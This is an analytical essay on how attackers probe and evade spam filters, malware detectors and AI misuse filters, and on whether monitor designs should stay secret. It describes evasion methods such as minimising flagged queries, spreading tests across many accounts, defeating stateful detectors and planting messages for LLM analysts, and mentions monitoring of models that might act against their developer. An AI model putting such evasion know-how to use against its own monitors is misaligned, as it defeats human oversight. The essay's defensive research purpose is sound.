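In most of the six cases, attackers changed something, looked at how the defence responded and kept what helped. The attackers differed widely in what they could see and in the resources each attempt required. In the table, "no evidence" marks points that the published accounts leave open.

| Case | What the attacker knew | Source of feedback | Cost of a test | Speed of adaptation | What the defender changed |
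|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters in the laboratory | That the filter weighs words; public text | None when guessing; yes-or-no verdicts when testing | One message (simulated) | No evidence, as nobody attacked the retrained filters again | Retrained on padded spam |
| Working spammers | Free filters such as SpamAssassin | Test accounts, delivery reports, blacklist lookups | A message, and sometimes an account or a clean computer | Within a week at Hotmail | Fresher training data, sender reputation, authentication |
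| Antivirus testing | Which products victims use; published research | Each product's verdict | $0.15 or less per scan at Scan4You | No evidence | Trend Micro blocked web addresses that testers had checked |
| Cylance and Proofpoint | Cylance's installed product; scores in Proofpoint's email headers | Numerical scores | Almost nothing for Cylance; no evidence for Proofpoint | About a week for Cylance; no evidence for Proofpoint | Cylance changed its model; Proofpoint told customers how to stop the leak |
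| Messages to AI analysts | That some defenders use LLMs, and what those models refuse | No evidence of any | No evidence of testing | No evidence | Search filters for such messages; advice to send refusals to a person |
| Misuse filters | The general design, from published papers | Refusals and visible switches | A request, sometimes billed, and a risk to the account | Within a week in Anthropic's contest; no evidence for real misuse | Retrained classifiers, charges for some refusals |

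The speed at which attackers adapt is the least documented aspect of these cases. The only figure for criminals adapting to a live defence comes from Hotmail, since the times for Cylance and for misuse filters come from researchers and contestants.

### What decides how far testing gets an attacker

Testing helps an attacker more when the defender can't watch. A malware author can test against a copy of an antivirus product in private, but Google can see every message a spammer tests on Gmail.

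How often the attacker can use an answer also matters, so a filter shared by millions is more worth testing than a personal one. And the attacker has to be able to act on the answer, which is easier when the problem is a suspicious word than when it is a blacklisted computer.

Theory can add a rough idea of how many tests an attacker needs. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer whose ideal message is blocked and who wants the closest version that gets through. Each word added or disguised counts as one change, because it makes the message a little less effective. For linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes and maxent filters, they proved that the spammer can always find a version for which

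changes made ≤ 2 × the fewest changes that would work

The number of test queries this takes grows only polynomially with the number of features, for instance as its square or cube, rather than doubling with each extra feature.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses, can submit any combination of them and always gets a correct yes-or-no answer. The classifier must stay the same throughout, and the attacker needs one blocked message and one that passes to start from. The proof also assumes that every feature is either present or absent and that every change counts equally. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close to the minimum as they like, even when some changes count more than others.

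An attacker can find a message that passes a filter without understanding how the filter works. When features are either present or absent, working out whether a particular feature ever affects the verdict can be as hard as problems with no known efficient general method. Finding a message that passes and stays close to what the attacker wanted to send is much easier. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended this result to a wider family of classifiers, in which the inputs of one class form a region without dents or holes. Its algorithms also work without reconstructing the boundary.

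Lowd and Meek's method did better than its guarantee when they tested it on Hotmail's mail, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. The typical run ended within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst was 50% above it. However, a polynomial number of queries can still be very large. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median was 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maxent, and one run took almost 6.5 million. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maxent runs, the attack could not start because the words in its two starting messages did not decide the filter's verdict.

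The more efficient attack in Lowd and Meek's other study needed only 4,262 queries against the maxent filter, and the words it found worked for many messages. It needed far fewer queries because it accepted any words that helped instead of looking for nearly the smallest possible change, which most spammers have no reason to seek.

### What a test costs

Suppose a spammer uses 4,300 test queries to find those words and then gets 10 million messages past the filter. That is about one query for every 2,300 messages. If the filter protects only 1,000 mailboxes and each receives one message, the same 4,300 queries come to more than four per message. The number of queries per message is 10,000 times higher, although the filter is no harder to beat.

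Now suppose that each test carries some chance of losing the account used to make it. The chances below are assumptions.

| Chance that a test costs an account | Accounts lost | Messages delivered per lost account, large campaign | Messages delivered per lost account, 1,000 mailboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 2.3 million | 233 |
| 1% | 43 | 233,000 | 23 |
| 10% | 430 | 23,000 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2,150 | 4,700 | 0.5 |

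Even at 10%, the large campaign delivers 23,000 messages for each account lost, so testing is worthwhile unless accounts are very expensive. Against the small filter, an attacker gets about two messages through for each account lost. A spammer selling pills would give up at that rate, but someone trying to steal money from a particular company might not.

A provider can therefore make testing less attractive by closing accounts sooner or making new ones harder to get. It can also reduce how widely each discovery applies. If 10 million mailboxes were split among 10,000 different filters instead of sharing one, and what beat one filter failed on the others, the small-filter figures would apply to every mailbox. This is an economic version of Graham's argument for personal filters.

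The example treats every test as equally risky, but a message that passes seldom gets anyone banned. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, separated the two kinds of query:

cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged

A flagged query is one that the classifier labels as bad. Earlier research had mostly tried to reduce the total number of queries. In the six attacks on image classifiers that Debenedetti and his colleagues examined, the classifiers flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. One attack looked very efficient because it needed only 328 queries, but the defender would have seen 244 of them as attempts to submit bad content.

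The researchers redesigned the attacks to make more harmless-looking queries and fewer flagged ones. This reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some attacks then needed hundreds of times as many queries in total. That tradeoff makes sense only if being flagged is something like 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as making an ordinary query.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The redesigned attack needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The original needed only 225, but 172 were flagged. To estimate how many accounts each attack would need, they used Meta's published rules, under which seven violations lead to a one-day ban on posting. At seven flagged queries per account, the redesigned attack would take about 12 accounts and the original about 25.

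Those accounts would get one picture past the filter. Changes that work for one picture may not work for the next, so at the same rate, 1,000 pictures would take more than 11,000 accounts, unless the attacker waited for bans to expire. The spammer's word list is much more efficient because the same words can go into any number of messages. The altered pictures were also visibly distorted, and the commercial detector was harder to evade than the models the researchers had trained or downloaded.

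Later work has refined these estimates in both directions. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes methods designed around the different costs of each kind of query, and reports reducing the total cost by up to 40% in some settings. But *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. And *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks work less well on real cloud services than in published experiments, where common mistakes inflated the success rates to over 95%.

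### Spotting a series of tests

Counting flagged queries is the simplest way to notice that someone is testing a defence. A defender can also compare queries with one another. An attacker making small changes to the same picture sends long runs of nearly identical pictures, which few ordinary users do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing past queries and looking for such runs, which made the attacks of the time easy to detect.

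The original system kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could evade it by using several accounts. A later system, Blacklight, compared each query with those from all accounts and rejected close matches. No attack got through in its developers' tests. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers can test this kind of hidden defence too, because its rejections reveal which queries it treats as similar. Attackers who used that information succeeded almost 100% of the time against four such defences, including Blacklight.

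Detectors of this kind also raise false alarms about people who have innocent reasons for sending similar inputs. For example, a security camera produces thousands of almost identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the order of the queries to distinguish attacks from innocent use. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, whereas a camera's pictures don't depend on the answers. With this extra check, the system detected all the attack series in the tests while keeping false positives to at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system. It also withstood the kind of attack that Feng and colleagues had introduced.

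A rate of 6% is still far too high for a public service to act on automatically. If one user in 10,000 were testing the defence and the rate applied to users, there would be about 600 false alarms for every correct one. A provider could use the detector to choose which accounts to examine, but not to ban people.

Using more accounts remains an obvious response to any system that judges accounts separately. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), one detector forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model, but that is a small number for a well-funded organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account, to train their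 own models on the answers. The same supply of accounts would also be enough for a great many tests of a filter. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests that providers make disposable accounts harder to obtain, for instance through stricter identity or payment checks.

Two studies from 2026 tried to find related activity across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) deals with attackers who split a harmful task among AI agents on many accounts, so that each conversation looks innocent. Its monitor gives every request a suspicion score and groups similar requests from different users. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, an LLM reads the related conversations together.

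With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 66% of the attacks and an ordinary monitor caught 55%. Each refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. That is about 30 times the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for their newest filter, though on different traffic and with different rules. The monitor's advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew, and a large provider has far more of it than the experiment did.

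The researchers also gave six people full access to the monitor's workings and had them attack it for two months. The testers produced over 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. They found ways to stop the monitor from grouping related requests, and the researchers then tried to fix those weaknesses. But the testers tended to reuse variants of the same attack when they changed accounts, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up, both for ordinary attempts to get past a model's safeguards and for tasks split among agents. Repeated testing can therefore leave traces even when no single account sends many tests.

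In the other study, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built a monitor to detect groups of accounts working together to copy a model. Khilar developed it on a million messages from real chat logs and tested it on 17 later weeks. It caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost none.

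These results come from small groups of users in which the attacker controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts. Khilar found no usable detector when the share was 2.5% or less, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. The monitor also could not distinguish copying from legitimate work. When a few accounts ran a standard maths test on the model, as a customer might before buying, the alarm went off in about 80% of weeks.

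Khilar's explanation probably applies to similar detectors. Ordinary users coordinate too, for example when hundreds of students get the same homework, and a campaign stands out only if it is more unusual than the most unusual innocent group that week. An attacker can try to blend in, but in Khilar's experiments, the campaigns that escaped every detector gained at most 42% of the ability that a detectable campaign did. A monitor may therefore make an attack less productive even when it fails to catch the attacker.

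Query monitoring also works better when the provider has other evidence. In one test, Khilar's method could find nearly all of a campaign's accounts once it was given 30% of them, which a provider might identify from payment or network records. The test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size, and it set the alarm threshold using more information than a real provider would have.

### Do real attackers just guess?

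Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers use simple tactics, whereas much of the research on queries assumes a patient attacker with a good algorithm. The title refers to the many academic attacks that use a model's gradients to calculate the most effective small change to an input.

The paper's title began as a question after people from industry kept observing, at a research seminar in 2022, that "real attackers guess". The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company on 9,000 phishing pages that its detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a sample of 100 others, the apparent tricks were old and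 easy, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages) or stretching its logo (11).

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on an optimisation algorithm. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the lower query count may have taken more human time. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human work.

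More papers make the claim than have evidence for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for systems that detect network intrusions, citing Apruzzese and colleagues and adding no new observations. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers might prefer trial and error, and considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best.

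The cases in the table fit the narrow claim well. None of the documented criminals, from Storm's operators to the malware writers who included messages for LLMs, computed a gradient. Even the researchers who beat Cylance did so by noticing a list of exceptions.

The cases fit less well with the broader idea that real attackers only guess. The attackers who wrote messages to AI analysts were guessing, since they apparently got no response. But Cutwail's customers, the spammers with Hotmail test accounts and the users of Scan4You could all use a defence's responses to decide what to try next, which is a slow, informal kind of optimisation. A defender who prepared only for blind guesses would underestimate them, but preparing mainly for gradient-based attacks would mean focusing on something nobody has yet documented outside research.

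Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers prefer simple methods because they choose the cheapest way to reach their goal, and skilled human work is expensive. AI agents weaken that explanation because they can supply some of the skill. In the lab that Sophos found, agents turned published research into tests of more than 70 evasion techniques. An agent could also write the code for a gradient attack on a stand-in model, so the work is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022. But agents also make simple trial and error cheaper, and the attacker in the Sophos case used them for that.

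In Debenedetti and colleagues' formula, agents reduce the labour that goes into each query but not the loss when a flagged query gets an account closed. This should make attackers more willing to send many harmless-looking queries to avoid a few flagged ones, and to do as much testing as possible on their own machines. I infer this from the formula and know of no measurement that confirms it.

### The attackers missing from the record

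All this evidence comes from attackers who were exposed. Researchers got inside Storm and Cutwail, Scan4You's queries leaked to Trend Micro, and Sophos's own product exposed the test lab. An attacker who tested in private, got past the defence and stayed quiet would not appear in these accounts. This is an unusual form of survivorship bias, because the most successful attackers are missing from the sample.

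An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 80 attackers test where defenders have a 50% chance of noticing them, and 20 test privately, where the chance is 2%. Defenders would document about 40 of the first group and, on average, fewer than one of the second. Private testers would make up 20% of attackers but only about 1% of known cases.

The phishing study has a similar gap. The company supplied pages that its detector could not classify with confidence, which left out any page the detector confidently accepted, and a better-designed attack is more likely to produce such a page. A finished page also does not show how the attacker arrived at it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the 100 pages, notes that confirming the strategy behind one would mean asking the attacker. A stretched logo could be a guess, the twentieth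 attempt in a series of tests, or an accident. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their 2023 presentation, giving the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Some missing cases make attackers look weaker than they are, and others make them look stronger. People who try a few times and give up leave little trace, and researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails. Security companies mainly see their own customers' incidents and have products to sell.

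The attackers' own records are the best remedy, because they can include failures and work that never reached a victim. The two fullest examples are Cutwail's servers and the repository behind the Sophos lab. Both show attackers testing against real or similar products and revising what failed, with no sign that they used gradients. These attackers lost control of their files, so their records can't establish what more careful attackers do, but they are better evidence than a search of an incident database that finds nothing.

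## Should the design of a monitor be secret?

The defenders in these cases differed widely in how much they kept secret. Graham published his spam filter and kept only his mail private. ClamAV publishes its detection patterns, while Cylance scrambled the stored strings that its network looked for. Anthropic published much about its misuse filters but briefly hid one of its limits from users.

People who favour openness argue that outsiders can't report flaws they can't see. Those who favour secrecy reply that attackers also read what defenders publish. For example, the owner of the test lab that Sophos found read defenders' published work.

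### Kerckhoffs's principle

The best-known argument against secrecy comes from cryptography. In an 1883 paper on military ciphers, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short piece of information that users can replace as soon as they suspect a leak. The design is hard to keep secret for long because many people handle a cipher system and an enemy can capture one. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system", meaning that designers should assume their opponents will learn the whole design immediately.

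NIST applies the same idea to computers in general. Its *Guide to General Server Security* (2008) advises against making a system's security depend on keeping its implementation secret. But NIST accepts secrecy as an extra layer of defence, and its catalogue of security controls includes concealment and misdirection to confuse attackers.

The parameters learned in training are the closest thing a classifier has to a key, but they make a poor one. Using a good cipher doesn't reveal its key, even to someone who collects many encrypted messages, whereas every answer from a classifier reveals a little about its parameters. An attacker could work out all the weights of the invented spam filter from six scored messages.

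An almost correct copy of a classifier can be very useful to an attacker, and even a poor stand-in helped the attackers of PDFrate. By contrast, an encryption key with one wrong digit is useless, because it decrypts the message into nonsense.

Replacing the parameters also helps less than replacing a key. A computer can generate a new, unrelated key in a fraction of a second. Retraining a classifier takes fresh labelled examples, and the new version still classifies most inputs the same way. Yang and colleagues' copies of antivirus products still agreed with the originals on about 96% of files after seven months of updates. A defender can change a threshold instantly, but only by accepting more false positives or more false negatives.

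Hidden parameters therefore can't protect a classifier as well as a hidden key protects a cipher. But the advice from cryptography still applies, which is to assume that the design will leak and to test the defence against people who know it, as Anthropic did in its bounty programme. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a design should remain secure if it is published, not that it should be published. Few classifiers can be relied on to remain secure in that case.

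### When openness helps both sides equally

Publishing a design helps honest testers find flaws, but it also helps attackers find them. Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that the two effects cancel out under certain conditions.

His model describes software with many bugs, some easy to trigger and others very hard. Testers find the easy ones first, so progress slows down. After t hours of testing and fixing, the probability that the next test causes a security failure is roughly

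E ≈ K / t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Now suppose that closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders did all their testing before they closed it, attackers face a failure rate of K / λt, which is λ times lower. But if the defenders' testers also had to work on the closed system, their t hours were worth only t/λ, and the rate is

E ≈ K / (λ × t/λ) = K / t

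If secrecy slows attackers and defenders by the same factor, an attacker's chance of success is the same as with an open system.

Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists the assumptions behind the result: there are many independent bugs, testers find them at random, and the vendor fixes them immediately. He didn't expect real systems to meet these conditions. He compared the result to a theorem in economics that different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions often don't, and the theorem is useful because it directs attention to the reasons.

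Classifiers depart from these assumptions in ways that mostly favour attackers. Fixing an ordinary bug usually removes it for good, but a classifier's mistakes are harder to separate, so correcting one can create others. Skylight believed this had happened at Cylance. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 likewise blocked more harmless requests.

Large numbers of obscure flaws also favour the attacker. Anderson gives the example of a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who needs only one bug, no matter which, will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 of the bugs, so the chance of having fixed the one the attacker finds is only 0.1%. A spam filter or misuse filter is probably closer to this case than to the ideal one, because there are so many ways to word a message.

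Publishing a monitor's design may also bring little extra help from honest outsiders. Hotmail's users reported spam without knowing how the filter worked. Honest users of a misuse filter will complain about false positives, but few people except bounty hunters and researchers look for false negatives to report.

But Anderson also gives reasons to distrust secrecy. Banks protected cash machine PINs for about 20 years with specialised processors that few outsiders had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had hidden the weaknesses from people who might have reported them earlier. Anderson also found that vendors often kept quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to act. Cylance announced its fix three days after Skylight published its attack, although critics thought Skylight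 should have warned the company first.

### How quickly a secret wears out

In 2004, the law professor Peter Swire considered how long a secret will last, which Anderson's model doesn't predict. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he began with the paradox that computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while military experts have long taught that "loose lips sink ships".

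Swire's answer depends on how often attackers try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they share what they learn. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first intruder, but it won't stop the hundredth if earlier intruders escaped and told others about it. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the model is only "semi-mathematical", because it ranks each factor as high or low instead of giving it a number. Those rankings are enough to distinguish a spam filter from a monitor that rarely raises an alarm and reports only to the defender.

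| | Spam filter at a large provider | Rarely triggered monitor with silent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Very high | Low, as far as the defender knows |
| What an attacker learns from each | Whether the message reached a test account | Usually nothing until someone acts |
| Communication among attackers | Forums, manuals and shared software | Little to pass on |
| Defender's chances to change it | Frequent, with plenty of new spam to learn from | Few, with hardly any real attacks to learn from |

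Hotmail found that keeping a spam filter secret protects it only briefly. The provider must then either keep changing the filter or rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as the sender's reputation.

A silent monitor can stay secret for much longer. Swire thought secrecy helped a great deal in surveillance, where the person being watched learns little. An installed antivirus product has few of these advantages, and malware authors who didn't know one another could share a test system through services such as Scan4You.

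Swire argued that computer security and physical security don't differ in principle. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know when someone has hacked their computer. His objection applies strongly to a monitor that rarely raises an alarm. If it raises two a year, the defender can't tell whether there were two attacks or two hundred. The defender relies on the number of attempts to judge how safe the secret is, but can count only the attempts the monitor noticed.

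A rarely triggered monitor also gets little of the testing that makes software more reliable in Anderson's model, so a fault in it can last a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's report, mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Secrecy is therefore most useful for monitors whose failures are hardest to see. A defender who keeps a monitor secret has to stage attacks on it, because real attackers won't provide enough evidence of its failures.

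### When hiding a classifier hurts honest people

Anderson and Swire consider attackers and defenders. Many classifiers are also used on honest people who would change their behaviour if they knew the rules. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, using the example of a bank that approves or refuses loans.

Applicants in their model can change their features at some cost, for instance by opening another credit card. They do so if they think it will turn a refusal into an approval and the cost is worth it. The bank knows this and sets a stricter rule to allow for it. If the bank publishes its rule, applicants respond to the real one. If not, they respond to a guess based on what happened to other people. The researchers define the price of opacity as

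price of opacity = error rate when applicants guess the rule − error rate when they know it

An invented example shows why secrecy can do a lot of harm. Suppose that creditworthy applicants start with scores of at least 5, all others start below 5, and anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points with bearable effort. The bank sets its threshold at 7. If it publishes the threshold, creditworthy applicants below 7 raise their scores to 7 and get their loans, while everyone who started below 5 falls short, so the bank makes no mistakes.

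Suppose the bank now hides the threshold from 200 applicants. Half are creditworthy, with scores spread evenly from 5 to 10, and the other half score below 5.

| What applicants believe the threshold is | Creditworthy applicants refused | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (published) | 0 | – |
| 6.5 | 40 | 20 percentage points |
| 7.5 | 10 | 5 percentage points |

When applicants guess 6.5, those who start between 5 and 6.5 raise their scores only to 6.5, and those between 6.5 and 7 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank refuses all 40. But the guess was wrong about only the ten applicants between 6.5 and 7, so the applicants' responses quadrupled the effect of a small error. When they guess 7.5, ten give up because approval seems out of reach, and others put in more effort than they need to.

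Ghalme and colleagues proved that hiding a classifier always makes it less accurate if the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the published classifier's error rate. They also proved that every such change is from approval to refusal, so nobody gets a loan under a hidden rule that they would have been refused if they had known the rule. Hiding the rule improves the bank's accuracy only when it stops enough unqualified people who would otherwise have gamed it, and they constructed a case where this happens.

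They then tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. When applicants had seen very few other decisions, hiding the classifier lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and it refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved had they known the rule. With 4,096 decisions to learn from, accuracy was still about 4 points lower. People with few connections on the site's social network had less to learn from. One applicant would have got a loan by doing nothing, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, and she misjudged the rule so badly that the changes she made led to a refusal.

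The experiment has limits. The researchers simulated how applicants would respond, and they measured accuracy against Prosper's own risk grades rather than whether people repaid. They also assumed that the bank used a rule designed for fully informed applicants. If the bank could predict what applicants would guess, it could design its rule to allow for those guesses.

Whether the result applies to a monitor depends mainly on whether honest people have to adapt to pass. The bank deliberately sets a threshold that many creditworthy applicants can meet only by making an effort. Most people who write to a friend never think about the spam filter, so hiding its threshold mainly affects spammers. Newsletter senders are more like the loan applicants, and so are biologists and security researchers who reword requests after a misuse filter blocks them. Hiding the rule from these users can cause refusals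 that make nobody safer.

Ghalme and colleagues left open how much a firm should reveal if it wants some secrecy. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues addressed this in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024). In their model, users have the same beliefs about which classifiers the firm might be using, and the firm can truthfully rule some out. They showed that this partial disclosure can make the classifier more accurate, even though it makes manipulation easier. The best policy may therefore lie between full secrecy and full publication.

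### What auditors saw and the public didn't

An outside auditor can examine what the public can't see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) offers a test of this arrangement. It discusses the risk that models used inside the company might act against its intentions. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors this internal use by reviewing past activity and blocking actions, and explains the limitations of both. The public version omits some material, including, according to the security writer's commentary, certain monitoring weaknesses that Anthropic wanted to keep out of search indexes and training data. A monitored model may have learned about monitors from public text, so published weaknesses could reach the model as well as attackers.

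METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, saw the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

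This is the clearest case here of secrecy giving the public too favourable a picture of a monitor. It also shows how an auditor can help, because METR could warn readers about the weakness without publishing the examples, from which attackers would have learned much more than they could from the review.

However, the arrangement depended on Anthropic's goodwill, because the company could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR said changes made after Anthropic's feedback did not affect its conclusions. The reviewers also worked only from the written report and did not test the monitors.

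METR had more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work inside the company, with about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

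Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a different reason from protecting a monitor against attackers. Swire's later work, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates security reasons for secrecy from competitive ones. A company may have both, and it takes someone who has seen the removed passage, such as an auditor, to tell which one applies.

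The public still has to trust the auditor. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but one member of its team had declined a job offer from the company, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Auditing has gone wrong elsewhere. *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a warning that some schemes for evaluating security products were so badly managed that approved products were less secure than ones chosen at random. Anderson had also observed that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the product after its release.

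### What the law requires developers to publish

Several US states now require large AI developers to disclose some of their safety practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must include how the developer manages the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

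New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

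California's law does not require a developer to publish a monitor's parameters or training data. Readers can learn from the published framework what a company says it does, but not how many attacks its monitors miss. The Illinois audits could help if auditors test the monitors, but will help much less if they only check that a company followed its own written procedures.

### Publishing the design and withholding the rest

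In the debate over Swire's paper, Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, pointed out that people who favour disclosure don't propose disclosing everything. A defender could compromise by publishing a monitor's general design, withholding its parameters and known weaknesses, and letting auditors examine the rest.

| Approach | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
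| Full publication | Anyone can check the monitor and report flaws | Attackers can test an exact copy in private |
| Full secrecy | Attackers have to guess or test | Honest users and the public can't tell how well it works |
| Public design, private parameters, audits | Outsiders can judge the approach, and auditors can check the results | It depends on the auditors, and attackers may still infer the parameters |

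Full publication makes most sense when attackers can already obtain the defence or when knowing about it doesn't help them much, as with blacklists of spam-sending computers. Another example is ClamAV, which resisted Yang and colleagues' best attack better than the other ten products did, even though its patterns are public. The attack didn't use those patterns, so the result doesn't prove that publishing them was harmless, but it does show that secrecy gave the other vendors little protection against an attacker with a copy of the product.

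Publishing a design can also do harm. The attack on PDFrate, for example, depended on published descriptions of its features. The risk is greatest for a defence that gives every user a score, so its owner should reduce that feedback before publishing a detailed list of features.

The case for full secrecy is strongest when a monitor rarely responds in a way attackers can see. Even then, its exact threshold and known gaps need protection much more than the fact that it exists. Attackers would mostly assume that a company's security staff review activity on its servers, so confirming this would help them far less than revealing which activity the staff never review. Hiding a monitor's existence also prevents honest people from objecting to it, as they did when they learned of Anthropic's hidden limit on LLM development.

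For most monitors that affect the public, the compromise is therefore the best starting point. The operator can tell people what the monitor is meant to detect, what happens when it flags something, how often it blocks harmless activity and how to challenge a mistake, without revealing a list of words or an exact threshold. Auditors would need the parameters, the test results, the missed attacks and permission to attack the monitor themselves. They would also need the right to publish their conclusions without the operator's approval, and to say when a redaction hides important evidence.

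Some secrets could also have a time limit. Anderson favoured publishing software flaws after a fixed notice period, because without a deadline vendors may do little to fix them. An operator could likewise keep a gap in a monitor secret while it works on a fix, then describe the gap publicly once attackers can no longer use it. The deadline can't be as strict as for ordinary software, since some of a classifier's weaknesses have no complete fix. In those cases an auditor could at least report that the weakness remains and whether the operator is making progress.
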